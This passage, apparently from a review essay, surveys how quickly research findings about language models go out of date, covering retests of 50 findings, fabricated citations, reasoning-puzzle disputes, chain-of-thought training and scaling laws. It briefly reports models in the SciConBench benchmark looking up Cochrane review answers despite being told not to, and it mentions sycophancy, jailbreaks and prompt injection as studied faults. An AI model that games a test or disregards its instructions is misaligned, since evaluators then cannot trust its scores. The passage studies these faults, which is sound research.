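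Bin Tareaf and colleagues blame the lag more on the choice of model than on the length of trials. They found that 62% of the trials had tested a model family with no releases since 2023, compared with 16% of preprints. Trials of families still under development were no further behind than other studies. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a team that began a trial in 2023 with the ChatGPT of the day and published in 2025 would count as having chosen a discontinued model, even though the model became outdated while they worked. The researchers also treated any study that named GPT-4 as having used the latest GPT-4 release available at publication, which hides delays for families that were still getting updates. Their comparison also includes only 22 trials. Slow research and the choice of old models probably both contribute to the lag.

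### How quickly models fall out of use

Researchers also use language models as tools, for example to sort documents or extract data, and in this work too, newer models have shorter periods of use. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, tracked the use of 62 models through 108,514 papers that cited them, with a language model separating papers that had worked with a model from those that only mentioned it. Use peaked after about four years for models released in 2019 and after about a year and a half for those released in 2023. Each later year of release was associated with a 27% shorter time to the peak and a 23% shorter lifespan, which Trišović defines as the time that use stays above half its highest level.

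A model's release year predicted these times better than its size, its design or whether anyone could download it. The method could account for part of the trend, because Trišović's data end in 2025 and she left out models whose use was still rising. A model from 2023 was therefore included only if it peaked early. When she repeated the analysis with only the models she had tracked for longer, the effect weakened only modestly.

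Scientists' use of a typical 2023 model peaked around 18 months after its release, while the median randomised trial in medicine appears 21 months after the release of the model it tests. This suggests that some rigorous studies are published after scientists have begun to abandon the model. The comparison is loose, because the first figure covers research tools across all of science and the second covers only models tested in medicine.

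### Which claims go out of date

Some conclusions in a paper may still hold after the model it tested has become old. Iacono therefore proposes judging each claim separately, and distinguishes model age (the time since the model's release) from claim currency (how far a conclusion still holds after models and products have changed). For example, a study's findings on whether students trust a chatbot's feedback may stay informative for years, while its accuracy figure may be outdated after one release.

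| Type of claim | Examples | How quickly it dates |
|---|---|---|
| What current models can do | Accuracy, rankings, "AI cannot do this" | Quickly, after a major release |
| How a product behaves | Refusals, speed, cost | Quickly, when the company changes the product |
| How models go wrong | Types of error, effects of wording | Varies; a pattern may outlast the score |
| Effects on people and organisations | Trust, learning, changes in work | Often slowly |

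The categories are sensible, but they are one researcher's proposal. Nobody has tested whether different readers would sort the same claims the same way, or whether claims in the last row hold true for longer. A finding about people can depend on what the model could do. For example, programmers who lose time correcting an assistant's mistakes may save time with one that makes fewer.

### Dated claims and checklists

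The easiest remedy is to name the model and the test date when stating a result. Iacono contrasts "GPT-4o, queried in September 2024, achieved 68%" with the same result written as a fact about large language models. The dated version stays true whatever developers release later. He also suggests that authors add a short note when a journal accepts their paper, listing the models released since they finished testing and the conclusions these might affect. He did this for his own paper. Google released two more models in the ten days between his closing the dataset and submitting the paper.

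Gringras and Salahshoor propose VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist that includes the exact model version, test date, reasoning mode, tools, prompts and number of runs. Three items would be compulsory: the model version, whether the paper makes a claim about the best models or only about a cheaper or widely used kind, and whether reasoning was on. Journals would reject a paper without review if it left out any of the three. The researchers estimate that reporting them would take about two sentences. A separate document setting out the checklist instead makes the version and test date compulsory, and they have not yet reconciled the two rules. Leaving the date optional would be a mistake, because much of the uncertainty in their own audit came from missing dates.

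Medical journals already have similar guidelines, such as CONSORT-AI, which requires reports of clinical trials to give the version of the AI system. But Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that only half of the randomised trials that named a model also gave its version or a comparable detail. They searched only titles and abstracts, so some of the others may have given it later in the paper. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an audit by Ko and colleagues of 159 papers in leading medical journals, in which 96.9% reported the model version but only 49.1% gave the exact prompt and 6.3% stated whether the model had web access. Researchers seem to report the details that are easy to provide, and a longer checklist may not change that.

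Researchers sometimes cannot report exactly which model they used, because a product name may cover several models and the company can change which one answers. Anthropic disclosed that requests to Claude Fable 5 that triggered its safeguards could go to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. Iacono used GPT-5.6 Sol Pro through ChatGPT to help produce his paper and could not find out exactly which version had answered.

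Full disclosure doesn't improve a weak test. A paper that describes poor prompts in detail will satisfy the checklist and still understate what the model can do. Because better settings and newer models cost money, Gringras and Salahshoor want research funders to pay for access to them. They have not estimated how much any of their proposals would reduce the gap. They plan to repeat the audit in 2028.

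Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest designing trials so that researchers can replace the model partway through. This would keep a trial closer to current technology, but the result would mix the effects of several models, and the trial would need enough participants on each model to tell those effects apart.

A reader can't learn from any of these labels whether an old finding is true of a new model. Someone has to repeat the test. Iacono recommends a small rerun on the cases most likely to change the conclusion, such as the hardest questions or the most dangerous errors, keeping the original results beside the new ones. Three of the 40 studies he examined clearly included a rerun of at least one test on a successor model.

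## Which findings survive newer models

In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) of Stanford University tested whether 50 widely cited findings about language models still held on 20 newer models. By September 2026, 22 had largely disappeared and another 17 had weakened. Nearly all the findings they describe concern faults or biases, so the results are a better guide to how long failures last than to how long successes do.

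### How the retest worked

The findings date from late 2022 to late 2025, according to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, which summarises a report in *Nature*. Eight developers released the 20 newer models between July 2024 and September 2026. The panel included large and small models, some of which anyone can download and others that only their developers can run.

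For each finding, Queen and Zou ran the same set-up on the newer models and measured how strong the effect was. They fitted a trend line to the results by release date and took its value for 30 September 2026. They then worked out how much of the original effect was left:

e = effect on the trend line ÷ effect in the original paper

This relative effect size, e, is 1 if the effect is as strong as the paper reported and 0 if it has disappeared. A finding counts as expired when e is 0.2 or less.

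| Verdict | Findings | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | 44% | Miscounting letters; errors in arithmetic outside base ten; missing facts in the middle of a long text; inventing citations; dropping a correct answer when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 | 34% | The reversal curse; questions that need two facts combined; instructions spread over several messages; some social biases; invented names of software packages; jailbreaks and prompt injection |
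| Persisted | 8 | 16% | Mostly preferences and judgements |
| Strengthened | 3 | 6% | Favouring the model's own writing when judging; praising what the user already likes; uneven "random" numbers |

The reversal curse is a model's failure to conclude that B is A after learning that A is B. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around a model's safety rules. Prompt injection hides instructions in material the model reads.

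### What faded and what lasted

Most of the findings that no longer hold were failures at tasks with a right answer, while those that still hold mostly concern preferences and judgement. One plausible reason is that a developer can check a model's letter counting against an answer key and train it to improve. No such key exists for how warmly to praise a poem, and users who enjoy praise may reward a model for giving more of it. Queen and Zou's results fit this explanation but don't test it, and there are exceptions. An earlier study found that models preferred abstracts written by AI, which is a matter of judgement, but the trend line reversed on newer models.

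A finding's broad topic was less useful for predicting whether it would last. Five of the nine findings about reasoning expired, as did six of the eleven about deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), compared with 11 of the other 30. With groups this small, the difference could easily be chance. Two kinds of sycophancy also changed in opposite directions. Newer models are much less likely to abandon a correct answer when a user objects, but they are more likely to praise something because the user likes it.

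The expired findings held for an average of about 16 months after publication, according to UA.News. The shortest-lived was a tendency to overcomplicate simple math problems, which lasted about a month and a half. The longest-lasting was a tendency to describe Black women as resilient disproportionately often, which persisted for more than three years.

This average understates how long findings last, because it leaves out the 28 that had not expired. Fewer than half of the findings had expired by September 2026, so nobody yet knows the median lifetime. Queen and Zou write that most findings had stopped holding or become substantially weaker within 15 months, but that figure includes effects that had weakened and still exist. In a blog commentary on the study, *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, Turner (2026) shortens this to "a few months", which the results do not support.

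### How reliable the verdicts are

Queen and Zou self-published the study online without peer review. Turner argues that months of review would probably have made the results stale, which is a fair point about a study of current models. But no journal's reviewers have examined the 50 retests, each with its own prompts and scoring.

Queen and Zou chose findings that other researchers cite widely, so the share of ordinary findings that expire may be lower than 44%. Citations take years to build up, so widely cited findings have often had more time to expire. Developers also have more reason to fix a famous fault than an obscure one, because a famous fault embarrasses them. Treating the 50 findings as a random sample of all published findings would give a 95% interval of about 31% to 58% for the share that had expired, but that interval doesn't account for how the findings were chosen.

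A finding can also disappear because it was weak from the start. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) describes how researchers rechecked their own study of how well language models recover the structure of a prompt. Of the seven claims and assumptions they examined, only one remained strongly supported, and they found these problems without collecting new data. If a striking early result was partly luck, a retest will show a smaller effect even if the models have not changed. Queen and Zou ran reproduction checks, which should catch some of these cases.

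The best way to tell whether a change in results comes from a better model or a different test set-up is to rerun the old model alongside the new one. This is often impossible because old models are withdrawn. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* reports that ten of the 15 models named in the study were no longer available on 17 August 2026.

The trend lines can hide large differences between models. Suppose a fault originally appeared in half of all answers. In a retest, three new models never show it and a fourth shows it in 30% of answers. The average of 7.5% is below the 10% threshold, so the finding would count as expired even though users of the fourth model would still see the fault often. Queen and Zou acknowledge that a finding can expire even if the effect stays strong in some models. Expiry dates are even rougher for early findings, because no model in the panel came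 out before July 2024. If a finding from 2023 faded before then, the researchers could not have observed when.

Old tests can also make newer models look worse than they are. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examined five popular tests of factual knowledge for outdated answers. A model that names a country's current leader may be marked wrong on a test from 2021. A researcher who reuses such a test could mistake an outdated answer key for a weakness that has persisted in newer models.

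### Fabricated citations

In a 2023 experiment, Walters and Wilder had ChatGPT, which then used GPT-3.5, write short literature reviews. They looked up each reference and found that 55% of the citations were fake. Queen and Zou later gave the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that these models rarely invent citations, though some still do. Turner reads their chart as showing that the best models' rate of fake citations is at or close to zero.

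For a fault that began at 55%, the expiry threshold is 11%. A model that invented 10% of its citations would fall below that threshold, but a review with 30 references would still contain about three fakes. The leading models have done much better than the threshold requires, so "expired" understates the improvement in this case.

Over the same years, fake citations became more common in published research. A team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University checked 21.6 million references in 500,000 papers from physics, chemistry, materials science, engineering and computer science. The share of papers with a suspect reference rose from 6.3 per 10,000 in 2023 to 23 per 10,000 in early 2026, according to Spider's Web's *Cytują badania, których nie ma. Skala problemu poraża* (2026). Two experts reviewed 400 of the suspect references and confirmed that 85.8% were fictitious. *LLM hallucinations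 in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 citations from 2025 were invented.

Courts have the same problem. Damien Charlotin, a legal analyst, has catalogued 1,459 legal decisions involving inaccurate AI-generated content. Fortune (2026) reports that such cases rose from two or three a month before he began the project to about five a day a year later.

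Topaz's audit cannot establish that AI produced all the fake references, because authors also make mistakes. Yin's results point more directly to language models, because the fakes were especially common in fields that had adopted AI quickly and in manuscripts whose wording showed signs of AI assistance.

Models can improve while the total number of fake citations grows, because the total also depends on how many people use the models. If models invented citations a tenth as often but 30 times as many authors copied references from them, the number of fakes would triple. Some authors also use older models, which Topaz suggests partly explains the increase. A paper published in 2026 may also contain references that a model wrote a year or more earlier.

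The 55% figure is therefore badly out of date as a description of the newest models. It may still be good evidence about the references people got from ChatGPT in early 2023, many of which are now in print. Iacono likewise says that old results in general can remain the best evidence about the system or the people that researchers studied.

### Repairing the test without the weakness

Developers can eliminate a published failure without fixing the underlying weakness. Once a paper lists the prompts on which models fail, developers can train new models on those prompts or close copies. Finlayson told Axios that AI companies spend their time "producing models that respond to observed problems", which could mean a thorough or a narrow fix. For example, early chatbots were notorious for miscounting the letter "r" in "strawberry". A model could learn the right answer for that word and still miscount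 letters in others.

Queen and Zou reused the original set-ups, so their results can be compared with those in the old papers. But their results can't show whether a fix extends beyond the published test. To find that out, researchers need new questions that probe the same weakness, like the newly written GSM8K questions on which scores dropped.

Queen and Zou class one fault, dropping a correct answer under pressure, as expired. Researchers at the University of Arizona tested for it differently, in conversations where people argued for false statements. Some models switched back and forth between accepting and rejecting the same statement, according to *Study*, the university's news article about the project. Slepian, a cardiologist on the project, said the problem was still unfixed after three years. A project that long probably included some old models, so it is not clear evidence that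 the newest ones fail. But a model that keeps its answer after a single objection might still give way in a long argument, and the published test would miss this.

Tay's *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* distinguishes "ghost references", which cite works that do not exist, from citations of real works that do not support the claim. Connecting a model to a search tool should reduce the number of ghost references, because the model can cite documents it has retrieved, but it may still misreport what they found. Walters and Wilder's result concerns only whether the cited works exist, so a model could do perfectly on that measure and still mislead a reader about what the works say.

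Web access also lets a model pass a test by finding the answers. *AI Is Already Giving Medical Conclusions. Are They Any Good?* (Jung, 2026) describes SciConBench, a benchmark of about 9,110 scientific questions. Each comes with a conclusion written by experts for Cochrane, an organisation known for rigorous reviews of medical evidence. The models were supposed to search for studies and weigh them, but many looked for the Cochrane review instead, even though Jung's team had told them not to. Finding a review takes much less skill than writing one, so scores could rise just because models got better at finding reviews. Jung's team keeps adding questions from new reviews, which reduces the chance that models saw the answers in training, but a model can still find a new review once it is online.

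Narrow repairs probably don't explain all 22 expired findings. Arithmetic in other number bases and finding a fact in a long document are general skills that developers had reasons to improve even without a published test. The three effects that grew stronger in newer models are also evidence that publicity alone does not get a fault fixed. But without new variants of the tests, nobody can say how many of the 22 weaknesses are really gone.

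### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

When a paper reports that models fail at a task, critics who think the test was unfair may dispute the result before any newer model comes out. A well-known example is *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple. They tested reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, on puzzles they could make steadily larger.

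In one of the puzzles, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes

2^N − 1 moves

or 7 moves for three disks, 1,023 for ten and 32,767 for fifteen. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is present.

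Accuracy collapsed once the puzzles passed a certain size. The models also wrote less reasoning on the puzzles that were too hard for them, and giving them the procedure for solving the puzzle did not help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that this pointed to "a more fundamental failure mode in reasoning models". That claim is much broader than the finding that some models failed some puzzles.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) blamed the models' failures on the format of the answers. The models had to write out every move, which for a fifteen-disk tower would take about 164,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at five tokens a move. The critics instead asked for a short computer program that prints the solution. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with very high accuracy, in under 5,000 tokens.

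The critics' experiment shows that the models knew how to solve the Tower of Hanoi, but not that they could carry out the steps. The puzzle is a standard programming exercise, so the models may have remembered a program that solves it. The critics called their test preliminary. Shojaee and colleagues responded to the concern about familiarity with more experiments on Checker Jumping, a less well-known puzzle with shorter solutions. The models failed even earlier on it, and giving them the procedure still did not help.

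Answer length is a poor explanation for failures on medium-sized towers. At five tokens a move, the solution for ten disks takes only about 5,000 tokens. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports a later Tower of Hanoi test that allowed 30,000 tokens. No answer was cut off, and the researchers concluded that the token limit was not the main cause of failure. The test does not rule out length completely, because a model that stops early to avoid writing a long answer would not get cut off either.

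The critics were on firmer ground about River Crossing. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) explains that a puzzle with N pairs and a boat for k people has a solution only if

k ≥ 4 or N ≤ 2k − 1

A boat that holds three can take at most five pairs across the river. The original experiments included puzzles that nobody could solve, and a model's failure on those is not evidence about its reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues replied that accuracy had mostly collapsed at three pairs, where the puzzle can be solved in just 11 moves. This reasonably defends the result for small puzzles, but the unsolvable ones still should not count.

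The two sides also disagree about what makes a puzzle hard. Shojaee and colleagues measured difficulty by the number of moves in the shortest solution. But in the Tower of Hanoi, a simple rule gives every move. In Blocks World, another of the puzzles, the player rearranges stacks of blocks and has many possible moves at each step. Its solutions are shorter, but finding the shortest one can be very hard. A model could make a hundred correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi and still fail a shorter puzzle that requires planning. A collapse at a certain number of moves therefore does not mark a general limit on reasoning.

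The evidence supports the fairly narrow finding that the reasoning models of mid-2025 often failed to carry out long or unfamiliar procedures accurately when they had to write out each step. One month after the paper appeared, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so readers who had taken the finding to mean that such models could not reason would have forecast poorly about mathematics. Developers have since released successors to the models in the dispute, and only tests on those successors can show whether the narrower finding still holds.

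### Tasks spread over many messages

Models do worse when a user gives them a task bit by bit than when the same information comes in a single message. Philippe Laban and colleagues originally measured a 39% loss of performance. When they repeated the comparison with GPT-5 and newer models, the loss was still up to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*.

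The retest covered six kinds of task: writing code, querying databases, carrying out actions, describing data in words, mathematics and summarising. The model received the same information either all at once or in pieces over several messages, so missing facts cannot explain the loss.

On Queen and Zou's scale, a loss that shrinks from 39% to 33% has a relative effect size of about 0.85. The loss would have to shrink to about 8% for the finding to count as expired. Queen and Zou also found that newer models still have trouble with instructions spread over several messages, but less than older models did.

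Progress was uneven across tasks, with the biggest gains in Python programming, where some models lost only 10% to 20%. Faults may fade faster where developers can check answers automatically, as they can by running a program, but this cannot be the whole explanation because they can also check mathematics automatically.

The simulated users in these tests were simpler than real ones. Laban suspects losses are larger in practice, because real people change their minds partway through a conversation. But a cooperative user might notice a misunderstanding and correct it, which would reduce the loss.

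The original study found that lowering the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are, did not solve the problem. The researchers recommend that when a conversation goes wrong, users ask the model to summarise everything they have requested and paste the summary into a new chat.

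## How published techniques become standard abilities

Unlike most evaluations, a paper about a new technique can show what later products will do, because a better technique can get results from an existing model that ordinary use doesn't. If developers later build the technique into their products, users get the improvement without having to know about the technique.

### From chain-of-thought prompting to reasoning models

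In January 2022, Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google described a way to improve a language model's arithmetic without training it further. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, they began each prompt with a few solved problems and wrote out the reasoning for each. One test question was how many apples a cafeteria had if it started with 23, used 20 and bought 6 more. The model replied 27 when the examples gave only answers, but when they included the reasoning, it subtracted 20 from 23, added 6 and replied 9.

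A later version of the paper includes results for PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters (the adjustable values inside a model). On GSM8K, the set of school math problems, PaLM's score rose from 17.9% to 56.9%. Both tests used the same model, so the whole difference came from the prompt.

Wei and colleagues also tested whether the model benefited from the reasoning or just from writing more before it answered. LaMDA, a smaller Google model, scored 6.5% with ordinary prompts and 14.3% with chain-of-thought prompts. It scored 6.4% when it wrote a row of dots in place of the reasoning and 6.1% when it gave its reasoning after the answer, so the steps helped only if they contained reasoning and came before the answer.

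Other researchers found an easier way to trigger the reasoning. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), adding an instruction such as "Let's think step by step" was enough. But users still had to know to add it.

Two months after the first paper, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues trained a model to reason without relying on the user's prompt (*STaR*, 2022). They had the model write out its reasoning for thousands of questions and kept only the reasoning that ended in a correct answer. When the model got a question wrong, they gave it the correct answer and asked for reasoning that led there. They trained the original model on this collection, used the improved model to produce a better collection, and repeated the process until the scores stopped rising.

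The model, GPT-J, had 6 billion parameters. It reached 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, compared with 60% when the researchers trained it to give answers directly. A model 30 times larger, also trained to answer directly, scored 73%. The method checks only the final answer, so a model could reason badly, guess correctly from the five options and then learn from its bad reasoning.

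Researchers published many variants over the next few years. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports that one of them, V-STaR, improved accuracy by 4% to 17% on common coding and math tests by learning from wrong solutions as well as right ones. *RL-STaR* (2024) lists others, including one for formal proofs and one that produced strong gains in small models.

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Bengio and colleagues found that the general approach was widespread by the end of 2025.

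| Step | Date | Months since previous step | Months since first paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting | January 2022 | – | 0 |
| Training on successful reasoning (STaR) | March 2022 | 2 | 2 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 30 | 32 |
| Widespread across developers | By December 2025 | At most 15 | At most 47 |

The technique therefore took less than three years to reach a major product and less than four to become standard. Most of that time passed between STaR and o1-preview. A reader in 2022 could have predicted that models would eventually reason step by step without special prompts, but neither paper indicated when.

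The lag also depends on which paper counts as the beginning. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) notes that researchers had already improved models' results with written intermediate steps, which they called "scratchpads". Wei and colleagues cite a 2017 paper in which researchers trained a model to write out its reasoning in words. If we count from 2017, the idea took about seven years to reach o1-preview.

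A forecast based on early tests of small models would have been wrong. With chain-of-thought prompts, the GSM8K score of PaLM's 8-billion-parameter version fell from 4.9% to 4.1%. Wei and colleagues concluded that the technique helped only models with around 100 billion parameters, although the score of PaLM's 62-billion-parameter version tripled in their own tests. Zelikman and colleagues then got around the size limit on prompting by training a 6-billion-parameter model to reason, with good results.

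### Compute-equivalent gain

A rise of 39 points on one benchmark is hard to compare with a rise of 10 on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, convert such improvements into a common unit called the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which developers would have to increase a model's training compute to get the same improvement without the technique:

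compute-equivalent gain = C′/C

Here C is the computing power used to train the model, and C′ is the amount needed to train a model that performs equally well without the technique.

PaLM's results on GSM8K provide an example.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Chain-of-thought prompt |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 62 billion parameters | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM, 540 billion parameters | 17.9% | 56.9% |

Google trained both models on the same amount of text, so their training compute was roughly proportional to their size. The larger model used 540/62 ≈ 8.7 times as much compute. The smaller model with chain-of-thought prompts beat the larger one with ordinary prompts, so the gain was at least 8.7, which Davidson and colleagues round to 9.

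The true figure could be much higher. Increasing compute by a factor of 8.7 raised the ordinary score by 8.3 points, while the prompt raised the smaller model's score by 20.3. If every further 8.7-fold increase also added 8.3 points, matching the prompt would take

8.7^(20.3/8.3) ≈ 200

times the compute. But this calculation extends a line through just two points. Davidson and colleagues used a similar method on another technique and found some of the results implausibly high. When extra training barely improves a score, almost any useful technique will seem to be worth an enormous amount of compute.

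The gain also varies by task. On SVAMP, another set of math word problems, chain-of-thought prompts lowered the 62-billion-parameter model's score from 48.2% to 46.7%. Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains when they repeated their estimate with newer models. They add that Google had trained the largest PaLM on too little text for its size, which made scaling look less effective and the prompt more effective.

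"AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining" (2023) surveyed techniques for improving a model after its initial training. Most of them improved performance on at least one benchmark by as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would have. Few required much extra training, but some made the model much more expensive to run.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as share of original | Cost of each answer |
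|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Over 9 on several tests | None | Up to 10 times |
| Learning to use tools such as a calculator | Over 20 on some tests, none on others | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Training on the model's own checked code | Over 22 on a coding test | About 0.04% | Unchanged |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a second model | Over 26 on a math test | About 0.05% | About 200 times |

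These gains give a rough idea of how far ahead of ordinary use a technique can be. Bengio and colleagues report that the compute used in training runs grows fivefold each year. At that rate, a ninefold increase takes ln 9/ln 5 ≈ 1.4 years, and a 26-fold increase takes about two years. A researcher who applies one of these techniques to today's model may see results on a particular task that ordinary use would not produce for another year or two. This estimate includes only growth in compute, so progress in training methods would shorten the lead.

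A technique can work well in a paper and still be missing from products because each answer costs too much. A researcher can afford to generate 100 answers to each of a thousand problems, but a company with millions of users may not be able to do the same for every question. The technique shows that a result is possible, but it becomes useful to most people only when the cost falls or the task is valuable enough to justify it.

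### How many techniques work elsewhere

We can see in hindsight that step-by-step reasoning succeeded. To judge a new technique, a reader also needs to know how many published techniques failed. The best counts cover changes to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models.

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang, Chung and colleagues rebuilt dozens of published changes to the transformer in the same software and compared each with a nearly standard version of 223 million parameters. They trained the models on web text, tested them on language understanding, summarising and question answering, and tested translation separately. Most changes did not meaningfully improve performance.

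The changes that helped were mostly minor, made the model larger or slower, or came from the same software the researchers were using. This last group suggests that some techniques depend on details of the code around them. Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the new versions, and all six who replied confirmed that the versions were correct.

They also tested whether better settings could make an underperforming technique work. They tried 25 configurations of one design, the Universal Transformer, and only two improved on their first attempt. The best reduced its prediction error from 2.40 to 2.265, still worse than the ordinary transformer's 2.182.

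Most of the changes failed, but the number of successes depends on the standard. A later paper counts about five out of more than 40. In Narang and colleagues' full results, 15 of 51 variants finished training with a lower prediction error than the baseline, five of them by only about 0.01 or less.

That later paper is a replication from the Chinese company Tencent. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, tested 19 mostly newer changes on models with 1.2 billion parameters and scored the models on 12 benchmarks. They trained the baseline three times to see how much its score varied by chance.

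Six of the 19 changes scored more than two standard deviations above the baseline. But with 19 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false success is

1 − 0.95^19 ≈ 62%

When the researchers corrected for this, two changes remained. They then tried both on a model with 3 billion parameters. One failed to train properly in all three attempts. The other, Softpick, raised the average benchmark score by only about one percentage point.

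One success in 19 is a strict count, and a lenient one would be seven. When the researchers retested changes that had looked promising in the smaller model, seven trained successfully in the larger one, and all seven beat the baseline. The change with the largest gain had shown no clear benefit at the smaller size. All seven were compared with a single run of the larger baseline, so an unusually poor run would have made every change look better than it was, but the gaps were several times the chance variation seen in the smaller models.

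Zhao and colleagues used the same training settings for every change, which is fair to the baseline but may handicap methods that need different settings. They also tested only part of one method, HyperConnections, because their software did not support the rest. The failures they report show that many techniques do not work as simple replacements, though some could still work with more tuning or in larger models.

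Passing an independent test seems to be a good sign that a technique will become standard. Narang and colleagues found in 2021 that two small changes, SwiGLU and RMS normalisation, improved performance without reducing speed. Zhao and colleagues describe both as part of the standard design used in Meta's Llama 2 and 3 and several other model families. A reader who waited for the retest would have had a much shorter list of candidates than one who believed every original paper. The retest may also have encouraged developers to adopt the two changes.

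Neither study measures how often new prompting or training methods succeed, and no comparable count exists for them. The failure rate for changes to the transformer is still a reason for caution about those methods.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Retests on small models can also lead researchers to reject techniques that would work in large ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues studied this problem in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) while trying to explain an earlier estimate that better methods had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

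Researchers removed modern components from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same prediction error. For most components, the increase was less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped: multiplying them together, including the gain from replacing an older design called the LSTM with the transformer, predicted a total factor of 21.7, but the measured total was 7.9. Multiplying the gains claimed in several papers can therefore greatly overstate what a developer would get by combining their techniques.

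The researchers then trained both designs at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly easy level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to the largest training runs of 2017 gives a factor of about 77. Someone who compared the designs only in small models would have seen the transformer's advantage but badly underestimated its eventual importance.

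Extending the trends to 2023 gives a total gain of 3,360. The move from LSTMs to early transformers accounts for a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and training data accounts for another 3.7. Because gains multiply, the researchers compare their logarithms:

ln(352 × 3.7)/ln(3,360) ≈ 88%

On this estimate, two changes produced most of the progress, and both became more valuable as models grew.

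The experiments used models with fewer than 30 million parameters, so the estimate for 2023 depends on a very long extrapolation. It is also about 6.5 times lower than 22,000, although Gundlach and colleagues cite research suggesting that the earlier estimate was around ten times too high.

The source of that estimate, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), reached the opposite conclusion about scale. Its statistical models allowed better methods to change how quickly performance improves with size, and the effect looked negligible. It analyzed real language models from the past decade, but the newer ones also tended to be larger, so the effects of better methods and greater scale are hard to separate. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments separate them more cleanly, but only in tiny models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the bias toward large scale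 as conclusively shown, but these experiments alone don't justify that much confidence.

If the bias is real, a technique's usefulness depends on how much compute its user has. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes in its main estimate that better methods help equally at every scale, but notes that the benefit could instead grow substantially with the training budget. In that case, a university team might find a technique useless while a company with a thousand times the compute finds it useful. Chain-of-thought prompting followed this pattern in 2022, when it lowered the smallest PaLM model's score and tripled the largest one's.

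### When developers stop publishing

Technique papers give early warning only if the important techniques are published. Google published chain-of-thought prompting well before reasoning models became products, so anyone could test it and build on it. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, to teach o1-preview to reason, but it did not publish the full method. The model resembles the earlier public research, but outsiders cannot determine how much it draws on STaR.

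Researchers' footnotes show that they have had to guess at details of commercial models. Wei and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the GPT-3 models they tested "presumably" matched certain published sizes. Davidson and colleagues could calculate training compute for the original GPT-3 and PaLM from the developers' papers, but for GPT-4 they relied on outside estimates and assumed that OpenAI had trained it on roughly 10 trillion tokens. Gundlach and colleagues could not tell how many developers had balanced model size and training data, so they could not confirm that the better balance caused the historical gains. Missing details already limit research on where progress comes from, though these examples do not measure how disclosure has changed across the industry.

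Secrecy makes the timing of a paper less informative. A technique that looks new may already be in a product, or a company may have tried it two years earlier and dropped it. A lack of promising papers is also weak evidence that progress is about to slow. Companies can announce results without explaining them, as OpenAI did with its experimental Olympiad model. Other researchers then cannot check whether the method works elsewhere.

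Outsiders can still discover techniques that take little compute to test. Most of those in Davidson and colleagues' survey needed less than 1% of the original training compute, and Muennighoff and colleagues published their s1 method within months of o1-preview. But few organisations outside the biggest companies can afford to test techniques that help only at large scale. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that such techniques produced most past gains, public research will increasingly miss the ones that matter most for frontier models.

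## Predicting the next models from measured trends

Forecasters rarely know which techniques developers are using, but they can measure how performance has changed and extend the trend. Some relate performance to the size of the training run, which lets a developer predict a model's results before paying to train it. Others relate performance to release dates, which requires no information about how developers built the models. With both methods, average performance over many tasks is easier to predict than the score on a single task.

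### The scaling law for prediction error

The scaling law that Korinek quotes predicts a model's loss, or prediction error, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and fitted this formula to their losses:

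L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Korinek's version uses the same N (parameters) and D (training tokens) but leaves out E, the loss that a perfect predictor would still have. E is above zero because nobody can know for certain how a sentence will continue. In the formula with E, the second term is the extra loss from limited parameters, and the third is the extra loss from limited training data.

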